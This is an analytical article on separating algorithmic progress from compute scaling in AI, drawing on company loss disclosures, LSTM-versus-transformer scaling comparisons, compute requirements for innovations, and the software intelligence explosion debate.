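| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The scores from Anthropic and Epoch AI differ by little more than two points, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's testing. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. For comparison, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

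That gain, too, comes partly from compute. Reinforcement learning takes compute, and reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also use more compute per answer. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from a setting that allowed 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Pretraining loss does not reflect either kind of compute.

Better pretraining also helped. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, although newer post-training may account for some of the gain.

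Anyone can measure the loss of models with public weights, which allows a broader comparison. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models rise when the loss of their base models stays the same. At fixed loss, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. About half of the recent progress in these models therefore came from outside pretraining, or at least from improvements that do not appear in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to closed models.

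Improvements in loss and capability also sped up at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for more than a year after that. In 2026, when the loss fell quickly, capability scores did not accelerate as much, so a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

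### Google DeepMind's account

Google gave more credit to scale, at least for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, which scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index in October 2026. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google credited this result to more compute and organizational investment.

Google's account differs less from Anthropic's than it seems to. Kaplan was describing several years of progress, while Google was explaining why one model departed from a trend that would already include steady algorithmic progress. "Organizational investment" is also ambiguous, since a company that assigns more researchers to a model will probably find better training methods.

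Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, though AI had automated parts of the work. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors. The two statements may describe different months or use different standards. AI could help researchers greatly without yet making the whole process significantly faster, and Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement in the interview to compare with the October finding.

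### Missing details and company interests

None of these companies named the techniques behind its gains, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's loss fell because of a new architecture, a better optimizer, cleaner data or a larger model. OpenAI's record also begins in 2022, long after dropout and the transformer appeared, so it contains no comparison of training with and without either of them.

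Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements, because the test set is its private code. Small differences in loss, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, may also mean little. Kaplan lists several choices that can raise a model's measured loss without making the finished model worse, including how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, extra training objectives, and data formats that differ from those in the test.

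The companies also have a stake in how people read the figures. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Anthropic argues that such limits would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, and its examples of capable models with unremarkable losses support that argument. Since June 2026 it has also asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and its disclosure that most of its 2026 models fall below 10^26 supports that request. Each company chose what to release, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

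Giving outsiders access solves only part of the problem. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

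## Whether algorithms and scale can be credited separately

Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent growth in model capabilities, while Google attributed one unusually strong model to more compute. Such claims require dividing an improvement between algorithms and compute, which is hard because the contribution of each depends on the other. New algorithms can make larger compute budgets usable, larger budgets make some algorithms more valuable, and researchers need compute to find new algorithms.

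### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search rather than on human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search and self-play brought similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first in each case, but progress then leveled off.

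The transformer partly fits this pattern. It drops the recurrent network's fixed order of processing and learns from data which positions matter to each other. The Vision Transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions than convolutional networks, needed a very large image collection to outperform them. Newer convolutional networks later caught up.

But the LSTM is also a general learning method with little built-in knowledge of language, so the bitter lesson does not explain why it fell behind. Sutton praises "methods that continue to scale with increased computation", but he does not claim that all general methods improve equally with compute, so researchers still have to find out which ones scale. All of his examples involved a new method as well as faster computers.

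The transformer therefore supports Sutton's advice about what kind of method to look for, but not the idea that compute makes invention unnecessary. Other inventions might also have worked. The recurrent xLSTM has since reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute, although it borrowed much of the transformer's structure.

### Innovations that make larger budgets usable

The two researchers who compared model recipes and datasets in September 2026 found that better data had helped more than better recipes. They warn against concluding that model research mattered little, because they think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. They compare this to replacing a sailboat with a container ship, which may be no faster but carries far more. As models, texts and computer clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training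 can become too slow. Better initial weights, different placement of normalization, and FlashAttention all help prevent these problems.

Compute-equivalent gain can miss this kind of contribution because it assumes that the old method would still work at the larger budget. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMS normalization and newer learning-rate schedules saved few operations in their tests but make training noticeably more stable and reliable. Methods for splitting a model across many chips make large runs more feasible without reducing the number of operations. Neither team measured how much of the growth in training budgets depended on such changes.

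Dropout similarly once made larger models useful on small datasets. On the Penn Treebank, enlarging an LSTM improved results only when the model was trained with dropout, so no part of the gain can be credited to size alone.

An algorithm's success also depends on the available hardware. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a method succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The transformer benefited partly in this way, since it uses more of a GPU's capacity than a recurrent network does. But a plain LSTM also needs more operations than a transformer to reach the same loss, and a good fit with GPUs cannot explain that difference because the number of operations does not depend on the chip.

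Better algorithms can also increase spending on compute by making it a better investment. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that efficiency gains usually cause companies to spend more on training, because a more intelligent system is so valuable. Some of the growth in compute may therefore result indirectly from better algorithms.

### The same advantage in different units

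Even if both designs train successfully at every compute budget, how much credit algorithms and scale each get depends on the unit of measurement. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer give the following values for reducible loss. The values at 10^22 FLOP are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, and the differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

| | 10^16 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Fall from more compute |
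|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 | 2.03 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 | 2.03 |
| Fall from switching to the transformer | 0.56 | 0.56 | |

Loss falls by 2.59 in total from an LSTM at 10^16 FLOP to a transformer at 10^22 FLOP. Switching to the transformer accounts for 0.56 of this, or about 22%, whether the switch comes before or after the increase in compute, so the contributions of architecture and compute are additive when measured in loss.

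The transformer's gap in loss over the LSTM stays the same as scale increases, but its advantage in compute grows. A transformer needs about a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP, and about 1/340 of the compute to match one trained with 10^22 FLOP. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so the LSTM needs far more extra compute to close the same gap at the larger scale.

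The two gaps in loss are equal only because of the budgets compared. According to the fitted curves, the gap widens to about 0.65 near 3 × 10^18 FLOP and then narrows to about 0.43 at 10^25 FLOP, where the compute-equivalent gain would be about 2,300. At that scale, the transformer's advantage would be shrinking when measured in loss but growing when measured in compute.

In other units, the transformer's share of the total improvement depends on the order of the changes, as the next table shows. The perplexity figures are calculated from the full loss, including the irreducible loss of 1.9.

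| Measure | Switch first, then add compute | Add compute first, then switch |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 22% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 46% | 6% |
| Reducible loss, logarithmic scale | 12% | 37% |

Switching from the LSTM to the transformer and increasing compute together reduce perplexity from 193 to 15. Switching before increasing compute lowers perplexity by 83 points, while switching afterward lowers it by only 11, because the added compute has already brought the LSTM down to 25. Measured by loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the transformer removes a larger share of the LSTM's reducible loss at the large compute budget (42%) than at the small one (17%).

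Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives 22%, 26% and 25%. These figures are similar, but they apply only to one particular increase in compute. If the budget had grown only tenfold, to 10^17 FLOP, the transformer would have received more than half the credit for the fall in loss. Its share fell to about a fifth because developers bought much more compute, not because the transformer became less useful.

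Researchers can still answer a narrower question, such as how much worse a model would have been if its developer had used an LSTM with the same budget. To do so, they have to specify the alternative, the budget and the unit of measurement, none of which is given by a percentage credited to "algorithms".

### How much compute researchers need

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined the reverse dependence, of algorithms on compute. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they build on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments. Barnett also measured hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform.

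| Innovation | Operations in the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware capacity (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| RMS normalization | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (splits a model's weights, gradients and optimizer data across chips) | Negligible | 50,000 |

The transformer took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the 2017 paper used about 1/15,000 of the compute that later trained Chinchilla. A single H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, could repeat them in about 11 hours at full speed. ZeRO took almost no compute to develop because testing it did not require training a whole model, but it did require many GPUs at once.

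Among innovations with more than negligible use, the number of operations needed grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then found that a compute cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

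Josephson disagrees about export controls, arguing that the most valuable innovations need large amounts of compute to develop and validate. One example is multi-query attention, which its developers tested in 2019 mainly on small models, where saving memory mattered little. Its benefits became clear only as models grew. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

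Barnett's figures do not settle this disagreement. They include only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, leaving out failed attempts, earlier research and most later tests at scale. They also count every innovation equally, so half of the innovations could account for almost all of the total gain or very little of it. The transformer is in the half that used less compute, and small experiments already showed its advantage, which weakens the claim that discovering the largest advances requires large compute budgets. But nobody could have measured its full value in 2017, because that value depended on compute budgets that did not yet exist.

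Another objection, which Josephson attributes to Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is that researchers may be able to predict large-scale results from small experiments. Josephson replies that leading companies' idea of a small experiment has changed. An experiment on hundreds of H100s is small next to a full training run but far beyond the means of most independent researchers.

### Whether progress would continue at fixed compute

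The question matters most for forecasts of what happens once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Better systems might find better algorithms, which would produce still better systems, even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Researchers call this possibility a software intelligence explosion. In a common model, it depends on

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)/(growth rate of research effort)

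If doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency, r is 1. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because better AI researchers speed up further improvements. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI researchers improve, and progress gradually dies out.

Estimates of r therefore depend on estimates of past algorithmic progress. Raising the assumed rate from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI now favors, roughly doubles r. But much of that progress may have come from training a few scale-dependent algorithms with more and more compute. In that case, the usual calculation credits research effort with gains that needed more compute. Ho calls this a compute bottleneck and now considers an explosion less likely than before, though still possible. Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation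 could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Tillman, writing for Forethought in August 2026, used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' work to estimate how much gains in algorithmic efficiency depended on growth in compute. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed for a given loss would then have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even this slower rate gives too favorable a picture of algorithmic progress, because it depends mostly on one invention, the transformer.

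The slowdown could be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but Tillman cites two studies in which its gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so they are better evidence that the gain grows with compute than of how large it is.

Tillman also gives a reason why scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. Each level of compute may make a new set of algorithms useful, and the sets already explored are a poor guide to the next one. If developers stopped scaling only after reaching 10^32 FLOP, AI researchers might find many improvements that do not work at today's budgets. This argument is speculative, but it is a reason to treat slow progress at 10^18 FLOP as weak evidence about progress at much larger budgets.

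Ho mentions other ways around the bottleneck, such as better training data and better environments for reinforcement learning, which may not need larger training runs. In the year before Ho's February 2026 review, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks data explains this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. But some improvements in data may also depend on scale. Tillman cites a paper reporting that filtering data helps at small budgets and does harm at very large ones.

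Barnett found that researchers could still have made many innovations under a tight cap on training compute. Tillman argues that such a cap would still be more effective than people had thought, because scale-dependent innovations are worth less when training runs stay small. Both can be true, since Barnett counted the innovations and Tillman is concerned with their value.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of r but argues that the effect is probably small. The bias arises when compute grows between when an algorithm is discovered and when its gain is measured. That growth is enormous over many years, but AI companies probably compare their newest algorithms with those from only a few months earlier.

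Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. To measure the gain, it estimates how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model. Davidson proposes a second measurement. The company uses the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with only the 2025 compute budget, then compares that model with the 2025 scaling curve.

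| | Usual measurement | Davidson's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute 2025 algorithms would need to match | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is the part of the gain that required the larger budget. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected gain of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than 3.3, and r would fall by the same proportion. Davidson wants AI companies to publish these measurements so that outsiders can judge whether an explosion is likely. The extra run in this example would use a third of the 2026 model's compute.

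The published exponents for the LSTM and the transformer allow a rough check of the argument. If the transformer's budget is held fixed instead of the LSTM's, the transformer's gain grows with compute C as C^0.39. A million-fold increase in compute inflates the gain about 210-fold, but a threefold increase inflates it only about 1.5-fold. Measuring more often reduces the bias further, because each improvement sooner becomes part of the baseline for the next. If improvements as scale-dependent as the transformer arrived in small steps over a year while compute tripled, four quarterly measurements would together overstate the year's gain by a factor of only about 1.1.

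Davidson's argument is therefore a good correction to the accounting if companies measure progress this way, which Davidson describes as a guess. Estimates based on published models, which often span many years, can still contain a large bias.

A one-year comparison also cannot show what would happen if compute stayed fixed for five years. The 2026 algorithms in the example came from researchers who had just gained larger budgets. Some of those algorithms might still help at the 2025 budget, even though researchers confined to that budget would never have noticed them. Researchers could make fewer such discoveries once compute stopped growing, and Davidson's measurement would detect the decline only after it had begun.

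Recent models provide some indirect evidence. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models on less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and raises the concern that international agreements based on monitoring large computer clusters would miss such models. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement does not rule out its largest models having used more. Anthropic's total compute for experiments was not fixed, so these models do not show what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply.

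*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates progress with both compute and human labor held fixed. Self-sustaining acceleration, which occurred in 49% of the simulations, requires AI systems to take over more research tasks and to need less compute for the tasks they already do. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than any other factor.

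*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests because experts disagree widely. Ho suggests repeating ablations at larger budgets and observing how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute. The second test would be closer to the disputed situation than any comparison of finished models, because it would limit the compute available for finding new algorithms as well as for the training runs that use them.
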